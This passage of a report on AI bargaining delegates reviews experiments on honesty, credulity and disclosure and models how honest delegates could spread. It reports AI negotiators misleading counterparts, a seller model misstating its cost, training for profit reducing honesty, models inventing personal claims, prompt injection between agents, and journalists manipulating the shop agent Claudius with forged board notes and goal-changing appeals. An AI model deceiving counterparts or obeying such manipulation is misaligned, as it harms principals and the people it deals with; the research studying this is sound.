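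Hardly anyone offered as little as 16 points, even to an agent whose earnings helped nobody. But participants kept about 3.5 points more when facing the agent than a person, and they proposed an equal split only a third as often. Linking the agent's earnings to participants' pay didn't significantly raise their average offer.

It did make them more willing to accept. The agent nearly always opened by offering 40 points, and refusing that could never pay, because even if the other side then gave up all 100 points, they would be worth only 40 after the delay. Participants still turned down 14% of the agent's low offers when nobody benefited from its earnings, but only 2% when somebody might. Money can't explain the change. Participants' own earnings counted only half the time in the third group, so a refusal cost them less than in the second, and yet they refused less often. (Each of the 26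 people made about five of these decisions, so the comparison depends on fewer people than the number of offers suggests.)

For a delegate that keeps 60 points and offers 40, a rise in acceptance from 86% to 98% is worth about 7 points per meeting, ignoring anything it could recover after a refusal. A delegate bargaining for a person can truthfully say that the money goes to that person, and probably should. But strategic delegates can say this too, and add a sad story about their owners. A verified honest delegate would have an advantage only if people doubted the others.

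Neither side in this experiment could lie, because both knew how many points there were and they exchanged only offers. The experiment therefore measures how much people care about a machine's share, rather than how they respond to its honesty.

Other experiments that Fu and colleagues review had mixed results. Erlei and colleagues found that many people preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI, even when that choice cost them money. Borthakur and colleagues found that people rejected unfavorable offers more often from an AI than from a person, but rejected favorable ones less often. In a study by Sondern and colleagues, people who were asked to imagine negotiating over a job with an AI expected to trust it less than a human negotiator.

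Shen and Jin, by contrast, found that consumers moved less in their counteroffers when they bargained with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was especially strong among people from poorer backgrounds. So people may trust a machine's offers more than they should, even before anyone has proved that it is honest. If that is common, bluffing software can exploit this trust, and proof of honesty would matter most to people who already distrust machines.

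### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

*Algorithm Exploitation* (2021), by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues, reports nine experiments in which people played simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with either another person or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI agents to be as cooperative as people. But they cooperated less with the agents than with people, and they were more willing to exploit an agent that they expected to cooperate.

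This is a problem for a delegate whose only protection is that others believe it is honest. Proof of honesty reassures people who fear being cheated, but these participants already trusted the machine and took advantage of it. Each player had only two options in these games, though, so an agent that cooperated had no other way to protect itself. A delegate that never lies can still shade its own offers and refuse bad ones from others, so an exploiter who trusts it gains much less than one who faces a bidder that always bids its true value.

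The tendency to exploit machines isn't universal. In *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies across Countries* (2025), Karpus and colleagues found that people in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with other people, while people in Japan treated both about equally. Yet the participants in Osaka offered less to GPT-5.4 than to each other. The two Japanese results may differ because of the games, the agents or the samples, so a company shouldn't assume that its delegate will get the same treatment everywhere in a country.

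Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche also found, in the coin-flip experiments described earlier, that people lie more to machines than to other people. Giving the machine human features made no difference. The second motive that Abeler and colleagues identified, wanting others to see one as honest, may explain the extra lying, because most people don't care about looking honest to a machine. A seller who would feel awkward lying to a neighbor about having another buyer may feel nothing when typing the same lie to the neighbor's software.

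So a principal who sends a delegate should expect the other side to bluff more, whether or not the delegate is honest. The delegate can reduce this by telling the other side that its principal will read the conversation. It can also ask for evidence whenever a claim would change its offer.

### A machine that keeps its word

The most encouraging result for honest machines comes from games played repeatedly with the same partner. In *Cooperating with Machines* (2018), Jacob Crandall and colleagues paired people with each other and with S#, a program they designed to find compromises and keep to them. According to GovCIO Media's *No Lie*, S# usually did better than people at reaching compromises that benefited both sides in the three games tested. Crandall said that about half of the people lied at some point, while the program never did. He added that two people who were honest and loyal to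 each other would have done as well as two machines.

Talk affected cooperation here too. The researchers gave S# a stock of messages that cost nothing to send, such as "Sweet. We are getting rich!" after a good round and "You will pay for that!" after a betrayal. When the program could use them, cooperation doubled and people found it harder to tell whether they were playing with a person or a machine.

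Most lies in these games were broken agreements. A player might propose a compromise, wait for the other to do their part, and then do something else. The partner could see this as soon as the round ended and respond in the next one. A buyer who understates what a bicycle is worth to them breaks no agreement, and the seller may never find out. So the results apply more to regular suppliers and customers, who can see whether promised deliveries arrive, than to a single sale between strangers.

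They also don't separate the value of honesty from that of the rest of S#'s design. S# punished betrayal and went back to cooperating when its partner did. It would probably have done much worse if it had let every betrayal pass, even while telling the truth, and it might have done almost as well if it had lied occasionally but still punished betrayal. To measure the effect of honesty, the researchers would have had to pair people with two versions of S# that differed only in whether they could lie.

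### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies lets people bluff against a delegate they know can't lie. Participants in Crandall's study faced a machine that kept its word, but they had no proof that it would. People who bargained with GPT-5.4 knew they faced a machine, but neither side had anything to lie about. The computers in Possajennikov and Saran's auctions always bid truthfully, but they couldn't speak, and the students never knew when they had faced one.

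A direct test could use the bicycle sale, with private values, free conversation and real money. The same model would bargain for the buyer in every meeting. In the first group it could bluff, and the sellers would know this. In the second it would follow a rule against lying, but the sellers would have no proof of the rule. In the third it would follow the same rule, and the sellers would see proof before the conversation began. Comparing the first two groups would show what the buyer loses by not bluffing, and comparing the last two would show what the buyer gains from being believed.

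The researchers would also need to record the sellers' claims, because an average price could hide opposite reactions that cancel out. Proof of honesty might lead some sellers to be honest in return, as cooperators were with each other in *Trust and Truth*, and might encourage others to take advantage, as Karpus's participants did. The researchers should also include a group in which a person bargains for the buyer, because people lie more to machines. Without that group, they might blame the delegate's honesty for a poor result that was caused by using a machine.

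## How honest, and how easily misled, are today's AI negotiators?

Honesty, scepticism about what the other side says, and skill in making offers are separate traits, and an AI delegate can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, it can tell the truth and still believe every lie it hears, or lie freely and bargain badly.

Scepticism can be worth as much money as bluffing. In the double auction over the bicycle, a buyer's delegate loses at most $13 per meeting by refusing to invent a rival offer, while a seller's delegate loses almost $29 by believing an invented one and about $30 by believing a false limit. (The buyer's most profitable false limit, x, was three-fifths of the bicycle's value to the buyer. Sellers with costs below x then sell at an average price of 5x/6, and their costs average x/2, so they gain x/3 per sale. The chance of a sale is x/1,000, so sellers gain an average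 of $40 per meeting over all buyers, instead of the usual $70.31.) People also lie more to machines than to each other, so a delegate will probably hear more lies than its principal would.

### Five models haggle over groceries

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 1,600 negotiations over ten cheap goods, using a repeated double auction. In each round, the buyer and seller simultaneously sent each other a price and a message. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices as soon as the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask. If they hadn't agreed after six rounds, neither gained anything.

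The researchers tested four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or each agent knew its own limit and the range of the other's. Five models each played 80 negotiations per condition against a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2, which was shown the true limits, then scored the agents for honesty and credulity in the 1,200 conversations where at least one agent didn't know the other's limit. It scored honesty on the five-point scale described at the start of the report. On the credulity scale, 0 means ignoring the other agent's claims, 2 means weighing them critically, and 4 means trusting them fully even against one's own interest.

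The table covers the negotiations in which only one agent knew both limits. The scores are averages over buyers and sellers.

| Model | Honesty of the informed agent | Credulity of the uninformed agent | Share of the surplus won by an uninformed buyer | Share of the surplus won by an uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 69% | 64% |
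| GPT-5.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 58% | 64% |

The informed agents mostly said things that were misleading but technically true, and the uninformed agents tended to believe them. Yet the uninformed agents won more of the surplus with every model, whether they were buying or selling. When both agents knew both limits, they split the surplus almost equally.

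Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest honesty score, although Anthropic's constitution prohibits both lying and misleading people with true statements. In one negotiation, Opus, acting as the seller, misstated its cost twice, once by giving a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

The agents' rate of outright lying is less certain, because the models that scored their honesty disagreed. In a sample of 640 negotiations, GPT-5.2 gave sellers the lowest honesty score about 3% of the time, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 13% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 25% of the time. One of the researchers scored 20 negotiations without seeing the models' scores and was stricter than all three. A delegate's commitment not to lie depends on the line between a misleading truth and a lie, so an auditor that used a language model to enforce that commitment could reach a different verdict with a different model.

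GPT-5.2 and GLM 5.2 each scored all 1,200 conversations. Both rated the informed agents well below the midpoint for honesty, with Opus 4.7 the lowest. Their credulity ratings differed more. GLM 5.2 rated uninformed buyers slightly below the midpoint for three of the five models, so "mildly credulous" fits the sellers better than the buyers.

### Why the better-informed agent got less

Agents that didn't know the other side's limit opened near the favorable end of the range they thought possible for it. In about two-thirds of negotiations, the other side could never have accepted this opening offer. These agents then conceded a lot, but they had started so far away that they still finished ahead. In theory, a seller who knows that the buyer would pay $700 can ask for $690 and refuse to move, but the models didn't bargain this way.

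Miceli-Barone and colleagues report average offers as fractions of the surplus. We can convert these to prices for the bicycle, where the buyer's limit is $700, the seller's is $400, and the surplus is therefore $300. For example, uninformed buyers opened at 1.29 times the surplus below their own limit, which is $387 below $700, or $313.

| Who knows both limits | Buyer's first and last bids | Seller's first and last asks | Midpoint of the last offers |
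|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $436 and $544 | $664 and $535 | $540 |
| Only the seller | $313 and $508 | $646 and $496 | $502 |
| Only the buyer | $460 and $607 | $838 and $589 | $598 |

A buyer who doesn't know that $313 is impossible has no reason to avoid bidding it, so ignorance works like a commitment to a tough position. The researchers compare this to Schelling's observation that weakness can help a bargainer. The informed agents behaved as if knowing that a good deal existed made them settle for it. The informed seller's last ask was $39 lower than when the buyer was informed too.

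Their misleading messages didn't make up for these soft offers. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and let the agents exchange only prices. Scaled to the bicycle example, informed sellers got $53 less than an equal split when the agents could talk and $29 less when they couldn't. Talking made no clear difference to how much informed buyers got.

The experiment doesn't show that lying is unhelpful, because it had no honest informed agents to compare with the misleading ones. Each model also played against itself, so its average share over both roles was always close to half, however honest it was. The advantage of being uninformed may also depend on the design, since every agent could tell that a deal was possible. An older and smaller model, Qwen3-8B, didn't show this advantage.

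Other research has found that models concede readily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), Crystal Qian and colleagues compared 216 people with language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading game. People and language models earned similar amounts, but the models made cautious, conciliatory proposals that other models usually accepted. People's proposals followed norms of fairness more closely and were refused more often. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, though the other players often rejected them.

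If models concede too readily, a principal can't tell how much honesty costs by comparing an honest model's earnings with a dishonest one's, because most of the difference might come from how the models set their prices.

### What training for profit changes

A developer could make a model bargain harder by rewarding it during training for what it earns. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its share of the surplus and giving it nothing if the negotiation failed. They used two training algorithms, and trained some copies as buyers and others as sellers.

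Training got the model better prices but made it less honest. Trained buyers moved the price in their favor by about 45% of the surplus, which would be $135 in the bicycle example, and their honesty score fell by about 0.35 from roughly 2. Trained sellers raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the algorithm, and their honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72. The reward included no term for deception. The same changes appeared when the researchers tested the trained models on goods worth up to $10,000.

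The more aggressive of the two trained sellers persuaded untrained buyers to pay more than the goods were worth to them. Scaled to the bicycle example, the buyers' average result per sale fell from a gain of $189 to a loss of about $9. A line of code that blocked any price above the principal's limit would have prevented the loss, but a rule against lying would not have helped these buyers.

Larger models need this protection too. In 180 bargaining experiments in *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept a price that would have left it worse off than no deal, and the researchers' software blocked the sales. In one case, a buyer with a limit of $41.40 tried to accept $55. In 11 of the 13 cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse.

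After the model was trained as buyer and seller together, prices moved towards the seller and more negotiations failed, even though playing both roles might have taught it to split the surplus. In one condition, the combined earnings of buyer and seller fell from 90% of the available surplus to 83%. The trained sellers also became less honest, but that doesn't show that dishonesty caused the failures. In an example the researchers reproduce, the trained model's messages were almost the same bland pleasantries as before, and only its prices were more extreme.

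Tests without messages give mixed evidence about how much the words contributed. One trained buyer lost nearly all of its price advantage when it couldn't talk, while the buyer trained with the other algorithm kept all of its advantage. The aggressive seller still got high prices, but its share of successful negotiations fell from 63% to 2.5%, so even bland talk seems to have helped it get those prices accepted.

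### When both sides can see everything

If hidden limits cause the trouble, agents that know each other's limits should bargain better. *Who Should Know What?* tested this on ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers told every agent to maximize its own gain. In the bargaining experiment, a buyer and a seller, both run by the same model, took turns sending messages, and whoever sent the last message could only accept or refuse. With partial disclosure, the agents learned that some profitable price existed, and with full disclosure, they learned both limits.

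The researchers scored each result with Nash's product, scaled so that an equal split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. For the bicycle with limits of $700 and $400, a price of $650 would score 0.56 and $690 would score 0.13.

When the agents could send six messages in total, full disclosure raised the average score for seven of the ten models. GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83, but GPT-5.1's fell from 0.77 to 0.57 and Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. The Grok agents reached agreement every time, up from 80%, but the agent that moved first took most of the surplus. Sellers got 98.7% of it when they moved first and 17.4% when they didn't.

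GPT-5.1 used the deadline in a similar way. Under full disclosure, 17 of its 30 negotiations reached the last possible offer, compared with 5 under partial disclosure. In 13 of those 17, the agent making that offer demanded more than it had in its previous one.

Short negotiations were worse, because with only two messages the first agent just makes a final offer. Full disclosure raised GPT-5.1 sellers' share from 69% to 97% when they made that offer, and cut their share from 27% to 0.4% when the buyer made it. Longer exchanges helped several models. Claude Opus 5.5's agreements under full disclosure scored 0.24 with two messages and 0.92 with six.

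Ignorance also stopped being an advantage when the informed agent could make a final offer. With two messages and the seller moving first, giving the buyer's limit to the seller alone raised the seller's earnings for all ten models, compared with partial disclosure. An honest delegate for a buyer should therefore find out who can make the last offer before it reveals anything.

In double auctions, full disclosure did more harm. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one sealed price, and the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. With partial disclosure, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. Revealing the exact values and costs reduced the total gains for nine of the ten models.

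| Model | Gains realized with rankings only | Gains realized with exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyers bid less than the sellers asked. In the bicycle example, a seller who knows that the buyer would pay $700 might ask for $650, while a buyer who knows that the seller would take $400 might bid $450. Both would have gained from a sale at $550, but they can't revise their offers in a sealed auction. The biggest losses came in markets where every worthwhile sale had a large surplus, which gave both sides more to bargain over.

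These results are evidence that openness alone won't make agents share the surplus well. But they don't test the conditional disclosure policy described earlier, because the researchers revealed the limits themselves and the agents remained free to demand any price. Two delegates bound to trade at the midpoint would score 1 in every bargaining experiment and realize all the gains from their sale.

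Information helps most when a deal is hard to find. The researchers also paired different models, and full disclosure improved the bargaining score for all six pairings when the surplus was small. In a separate experiment, two agents bartered up to ten kinds of goods. With ten kinds, GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum when the agents knew each other's exact preferences.

Another option is to give the information to a mediator. In 30 of the barter markets, a third copy of the model proposed a trade that each agent could only accept or reject. When the mediator knew everyone's exact values, the results were close to the best possible. Direct negotiation worked better when the agents knew less. This supports running two delegates in a place that neither side controls and releasing only the result, as long as the mediator serves both sides.

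### A lie that lost the sale

A conversation from *Who Should Know What?* shows a dishonest agent bargaining badly. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of $22.40, and a GPT-5.1 buyer had a limit of $26.60. Each knew only its own figure. The buyer offered $23.30 and then $25. The seller replied that $25 was below its cost and asked for $34, although it had worked out in its private reasoning that $25 would bring a profit of $2.60.

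In its private reasoning, the buyer then treated the false claim as evidence and concluded that the seller's cost was probably a little above $25. It raised its offer to $26 and called this the best it could do, which was also slightly untrue. The seller had one message left and could have earned $3.60 by accepting, but it repeated that the offer was below its cost and refused, so neither side gained anything.

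The lie raised the buyer's offer by a dollar, but the seller lost the sale because it stuck to its story when it should have accepted. A more skilful liar would have taken the $26, and so would an honest seller that had just said "I'd like more than $25".

Scepticism improved the outcome in other conversations. In the barter game, a GPT-5.1 agent called its new proposal "more balanced" although the proposal raised its own share from 27% to 93%. The other agent objected, and they settled on a more even trade. In another negotiation, a Gemini agent challenged GPT-5.1's claim that no beneficial trade existed, and they reached a trade with the largest possible joint gain.

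### Stronger models and tougher instructions

Stronger models got better deals in a market with real goods. For Project Deal, Anthropic ran four versions of its office marketplace at once. In two of them, it randomly assigned each employee a delegate running on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These are large differences for goods that sold for about $20 on average. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

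Participants gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these versions and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results from the Haiku version.

Some participants asked for a friendly delegate, while others wanted one that would start with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but the difference shrank to about $1 once the researchers accounted for their much higher starting prices. With only 69 people, the study could easily have missed a small effect. It also tested toughness rather than dishonesty, but it gives principals little reason to think that a delegate must be ruthless to get a decent price.

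The same pattern appeared in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees at six offices sent Claude delegates to trade books for them. The researchers replayed each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

The main weakness in these markets was that the delegates knew too little about their principals. After a five-minute chat, each delegate ranked ten books by how much it expected its principal to like them. The delegates put 61% of pairs in the same order as their principals did, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A delegate with so little knowledge could honestly state its principal's preferences and still be wrong about many of them.

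Instructions made more difference in a competition that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). Entrants wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, which then bargained with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on all the main measures. Positive language, gratitude and questions were associated with more deals, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. These are correlations, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written prompts that were better in other ways. The entrants also put more work into their instructions than participants in Project Deal, who mentioned their preferred tactics in an interview of less than ten minutes.

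An agent can be warm without saying anything false, for example by thanking the other side and asking what it needs, but a warm agent can still be manipulative. Some entrants used prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message so that the other agent would obey them. A delegate that never lies has no defense against this unless it can distinguish its principal's instructions from its opponent's messages.

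Models also say false things that don't get anyone a better price. In Project Deal, two delegates were arranging for one employee to spend a day with the other's dog when one delegate apologized for a late reply and said it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated teams where each user had a separate agent, and found that some agents made unsupported claims about other people. A developer who wants an honest delegate therefore has to prevent invention as well as bluffing, because a counterpart who catches the delegate in a pointless falsehood will have less reason to believe it about the price.

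### The shop that gave away its stock

The clearest case of credulity comes from a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude run under the name Claudius. According to Anthropic, employees goaded Claudius into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

Anthropic later moved the experiment to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where nearly 70 journalists could talk to the agent, Claudius. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that they twice convinced it to cut every price to zero, first by persuading it to embrace its "communist roots" and then by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of its AI supervisor. Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them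 all away. By the end, it had lost more than $1,000.

Claudius didn't lose this money by being honest. The journalists didn't need it to reveal its costs, and it could have refused their requests without saying anything false. Permission to bluff about prices wouldn't have helped either, because Claudius accepted an order to charge nothing.

The two tricks call for different defenses. The forged notes contained a false factual claim, which Claudius could have caught by checking with the board through a separate channel. The appeal to communism gave the agent no fact to check because it worked by changing what the agent was trying to achieve. To resist it, the agent needed a fixed rule that customers can't change its goals or authority. A minimum price enforced in ordinary code would have stopped both tricks.

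The journalists were trying to break the shop, and most customers would try less hard. But a delegate that bargains with thousands of strangers will meet some who try, and anyone who finds a trick that works can share it.

### How sceptical should a delegate be?

A delegate that ignored every claim would be safe from lies but would miss good deals. In the earlier example of sellers who may have a rival offer, the buyer should believe their claims only if more than a third of sellers are honest. The right amount of trust depends on who is speaking and how often such people lie, so no single credulity score is best for every market.

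To measure this, researchers would have to test models against opponents other than copies of themselves. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest scripted opponents, some truthful and some deceptive. A buyer's delegate could meet the same scripted seller many times, with the seller claiming to have a rival offer and the claim being true in a known share of cases. Researchers could measure how far the delegate believes the seller by how much its bid changes after the claim, and could check whether it lies by comparing its statements with its instructions. Its earnings against a seller that makes no claims would measure its skill.

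## What happens as honest delegates spread?

Principals can switch delegates when they see that others are earning more. Each switch changes the mix of parties that everyone else meets, so a kind of delegate that earns more than the others when it is rare may stop doing so once it is common, or the reverse. The calculations below use the bicycle payoffs and assume that principals gradually move to whichever kind of delegate earns more. This assumption may not hold for individuals, since people with weaker delegates in Project Deal didn't notice that they were getting worse deals. Developers and large companies can compare thousands of sales, so they are more likely to notice a difference of a few dollars.

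### Truthful bidders need each other's company

Against a truthful bidder, a strategic bargainer who recognizes it averages $111.11 per meeting, while another truthful bidder averages $83.33. Against a strategic bargainer, another strategic bargainer averages $70.31, while a truthful bidder it recognizes averages $37.04. Being strategic therefore earns $27.78 more in the first case and $33.27 more in the second. If parties meet at random, truthful bidders earn less whatever their share of the population, and that share shrinks to zero.

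They can survive if they meet each other often enough. Let r be the assortment, meaning that a party meets its own kind with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. When truthful bidders are very rare, their random meetings are nearly all with strategic bargainers. They average 83.33r + 37.04(1 − r), while the strategic bargainers average $70.31. Truthful bidders gain ground only if

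46.29r > 33.27, so r > 0.72.

Keeping a whole population truthful is slightly easier. A lone strategic newcomer would average 70.31r + 111.11(1 − r) dollars, which is less than $83.33 if r exceeds 0.68. If r is between 0.68 and the earlier threshold, the outcome depends on the initial share of truthful bidders. With r at 0.70, they take over if they start as more than about 53% of the population and disappear otherwise.

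These requirements are high. By comparison, if one full sibling carries a rare gene, the other has only a one-half chance of carrying it. Truthful bidders would need less assortment if they hid their honesty. A rare truthful bidder whom nobody recognizes averages $52.08 with a strategic bargainer, so an assortment of 0.58 would be enough for truthful bidders to gain ground. They would have to meet each other through something other than recognition, such as trading within a club. Hiding also works only while truthful bidders are rare, since strategic bargainers will eventually notice that low offers succeed more often than they used to.

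### Delegates that disclose only to each other

Delegates with conditional disclosure can spread without assortment. When two of them meet, they disclose, trade at the midpoint and average $83.33 each. With anyone else they make the usual shaded offers and average $70.31, as bluffers do with each other. If a share x of the population has adopted such delegates, each adopter averages 13.02x dollars more per meeting than a bluffer. This difference is never negative, so if verification is free, adoption can start with two principals and spread to everyone. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* reviews commitment games, including a version by Kalai and colleagues that also lets players decline to commit and play the ordinary game instead.

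Verification is unlikely to be free, however. If an adopter has to spend $5 on checking the other side at every meeting, adoption pays only when

13.02x > 5, so x > 0.38.

Below 38% adoption, adopters lose money and go back to bluffing. Above it, each new adopter makes adoption more attractive to the next, until everyone has adopted and averages $78.33 after paying for the check. Universal bluffing and universal adoption are therefore both stable, and a population of bluffers can keep bluffing even though everyone would be $8.02 per meeting better off if all adopted. If the check cost more than $13.02, it wouldn't be worth buying at any level of adoption.

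The tipping point depends on when the delegate pays for the check. It could first ask whether the other side claims to have a disclosing delegate and pay only if the answer is yes. While adopters are rare, it would hardly ever pay, and each $5 check on a genuine adopter would bring in $13.02. Adoption could then grow from almost nothing. A bluffer could still say yes and make the adopter waste $5, but it would gain nothing if the check was reliable.

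A fixed cost can't be avoided this way. If certifying a delegate costs $100 a year, a company that holds 100 meetings a year pays $1 for each, and adopting becomes profitable once about 8% of the others have adopted. Someone who bargains four times a year pays $25 per meeting and never recovers it. The first adopters are therefore likely to be firms that buy or sell constantly, or developers that can spread the cost of one certificate over many users.

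All of this assumes that principals brief their delegates honestly. If they enter false limits, disclosure gains them nothing and the $5 is wasted.

### Choosing a delegate after seeing the bicycle

A principal who already knows what the bicycle is worth may choose differently from one who has to decide beforehand. If every seller discloses and splits the surplus, a disclosing buyer with value V buys with probability V/1,000 and keeps V/4 per sale on average. In the bluffing game, a buyer with a value of at least $250 buys with probability (V − 250)/1,000 and keeps an average of (V − 250)/2. The buyer's average gains per meeting are therefore

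with disclosure: V²/4,000
with bluffing: (V − 250)²/2,000.

They are equal when V = √2 × (V − 250), which gives a value of about $854.

| Buyer's value | Average gain with disclosure | Average gain in the bluffing game |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $22.50 | $1.25 |
| $500 | $62.50 | $31.25 |
| $700 | $122.50 | $101.25 |
| $900 | $202.50 | $211.25 |
| $1,000 | $250.00 | $281.25 |

Buyers with values above $854 do better in the bluffing game, even if all sellers would disclose to them. A buyer with a value of $1,000 loses few sales by shading her bid and pays an average of $625 instead of $750. Sellers with costs below about $146 have the same reason to avoid disclosure.

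But refusing to use a delegate may reveal that these buyers have high values. If only buyers with values above $854 refuse, a seller who can name a final price will never charge a refuser less than $854. Against such sellers, the buyer with a value of $1,000 averages $125, half of what it would get by disclosing. Buyers with values just above $854 gain almost nothing, so they adopt delegates first. Sellers then infer even higher values for the remaining refusers, and refusal unravels in the same way as silence about a bicycle's condition.

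This takes time because people also go without delegates for other reasons. When 85% of buyers with values below $854 have no delegate, buyers with values above $854 make up only 17% of those without one. That is close to their 15% share of all buyers, so a seller can infer little from the lack of a delegate. Once only 10% of the buyers below $854 lack a delegate, 63% of the buyers without one have values above $854. As delegates spread, pressure therefore grows on those who hold out, including people who simply dislike software and now pay more because sellers mistake them for keen buyers.

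Unravelling isn't the only possible result. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers a similar worry, that letting people show genetic test results to insurers would force everyone to do so. It proves that, under its assumptions, voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any division of gains that a neutral party could bring about by controlling what the insurer learns, including the division that is best on average for the person being insured. Sellers in the bicycle market might similarly treat a missing delegate as meaningless, and buyers' choices about whether to use one might make that belief correct. The theorem shows that such outcomes are possible, but not that a market will reach them.

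Principals can avoid the problem by choosing before they know their values. A company could commit for a year to using its delegate for every purchase and let sellers check that it does. If it used the delegate only when its value was below $854 and sellers didn't notice, it would gain an average of $2.16 more per meeting. That is small compared with the $13.02 it could lose if sellers stopped believing its delegate. But a buyer who has just found a bicycle worth $1,000 to them would gain $31 by bargaining without the delegate.

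### Why honest and dishonest people coexist

Bluffers may also survive because honest parties stop checking. The economist Robert Frank studied how honesty survives among people in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). Someone who blushes when lying suffers for it at that moment, but benefits if others know they blush and trust them with valuable work. Koliofotis (2021) explains in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* that honest and dishonest people in Frank's model play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Each type gives off clues to its character, such as posture or facial expression, and honest people must give up some of their payoff to read them.

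According to *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a summary of Frank's argument on the teaching site Living Economics, dishonest people would have to deal with each other and would die out if they had the letter D on their foreheads. But investigating everyone is expensive, so some dishonest people get through, and the more expensive it is, the more of them there are.

The bicycle market can illustrate how such a mixture arises. Suppose honest traders can pay $5 to check whether the other side is honest or strategic. Traders who check bid truthfully to honest traders and shade their offers to everyone else, while those who don't check bid truthfully to everyone. A check saves $33.27 when the other side is strategic, so it is worth $5 only if more than 15% of traders are strategic.

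When there are fewer strategic traders than this, honest ones stop checking. A strategic trader who notices that nobody is asking for proof bids accordingly and averages $111.11. Strategic traders then become more common until checking pays again. The market settles at about 85% honest traders, who skip about 17% of their checks, and everyone averages about $76. It gets there only if honest traders start above the 38% tipping point. If a check cost $8, the strategic share would rise to 24%. If it cost more than about $9.36, honest traders would stop checking before they were common enough to recover its cost, and would disappear.

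A delegate with a fixed rule to check every counterpart can do better than this, because it keeps checking when bluffers become rare. But a principal in a fully honest market saves $5 per meeting by switching to a delegate that skips the check. Once about a fifth of delegates skip it, a bluffer can earn as much as a delegate that still checks. Developers therefore need to make verification so cheap and automatic that nobody bothers to remove it.

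Frank's argument also depends on how well people can recognize honesty. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005). Their participants predicted better than chance who would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but selfish participants still earned more than those who cooperated when they expected cooperation in return. Fehr and Fischbacher concluded that evolution would favor the selfish ones. This is a serious objection by Frank's own standard. In his reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), he repeated that economists may assume motives beyond narrow self-interest only if they can plausibly show that those motives don't handicap people in competition for resources.

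In the bicycle sale, a delegate should disclose only when it is at least 72% sure that the other side is honest, so guessing better than chance isn't enough there either. The threshold comes from the same calculation as for assortment, because a delegate that discloses to a bluffer does no better than a truthful bidder.

### When others can see what a bargainer is like

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied which motives survive when people act on them but multiply according to what they earn. If people can't see each other's motives, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which each party's conduct is a best reply to the other's. If people can see each other's motives, a stable outcome must be efficient, because a newcomer can treat the existing population exactly as its members treat each other while cooperating with its own kind.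 A delegate that discloses conditionally does the same, so it can enter a population of bluffers when a truthful bidder can't.

Dekel and colleagues found that even a very small chance of seeing the other side's motives in a given meeting can upset an inefficient equilibrium. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that the quality of the signal about motives matters more than its frequency. If the signal conveys almost nothing, all strict equilibria (those in which any party would do worse by changing its conduct) remain stable however often people receive it.

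The bicycle figures show why. Suppose a free and conclusive check works in one meeting out of fifty. In a population of adopters it adds only 26 cents per meeting on average, but it never costs anything, so adoption can spread. Now suppose instead that every meeting offers a clue, such as a scrupulous tone, that bluffers sometimes show too. If 1% of traders are honest, the clue must be about 250 times as common among honest traders as among bluffers before a delegate can be 72% sure that the other trader is honest. If half are honest, 2.6 times as common is enough. Weak evidence of honesty can therefore help sustain an honest market but can hardly start one.

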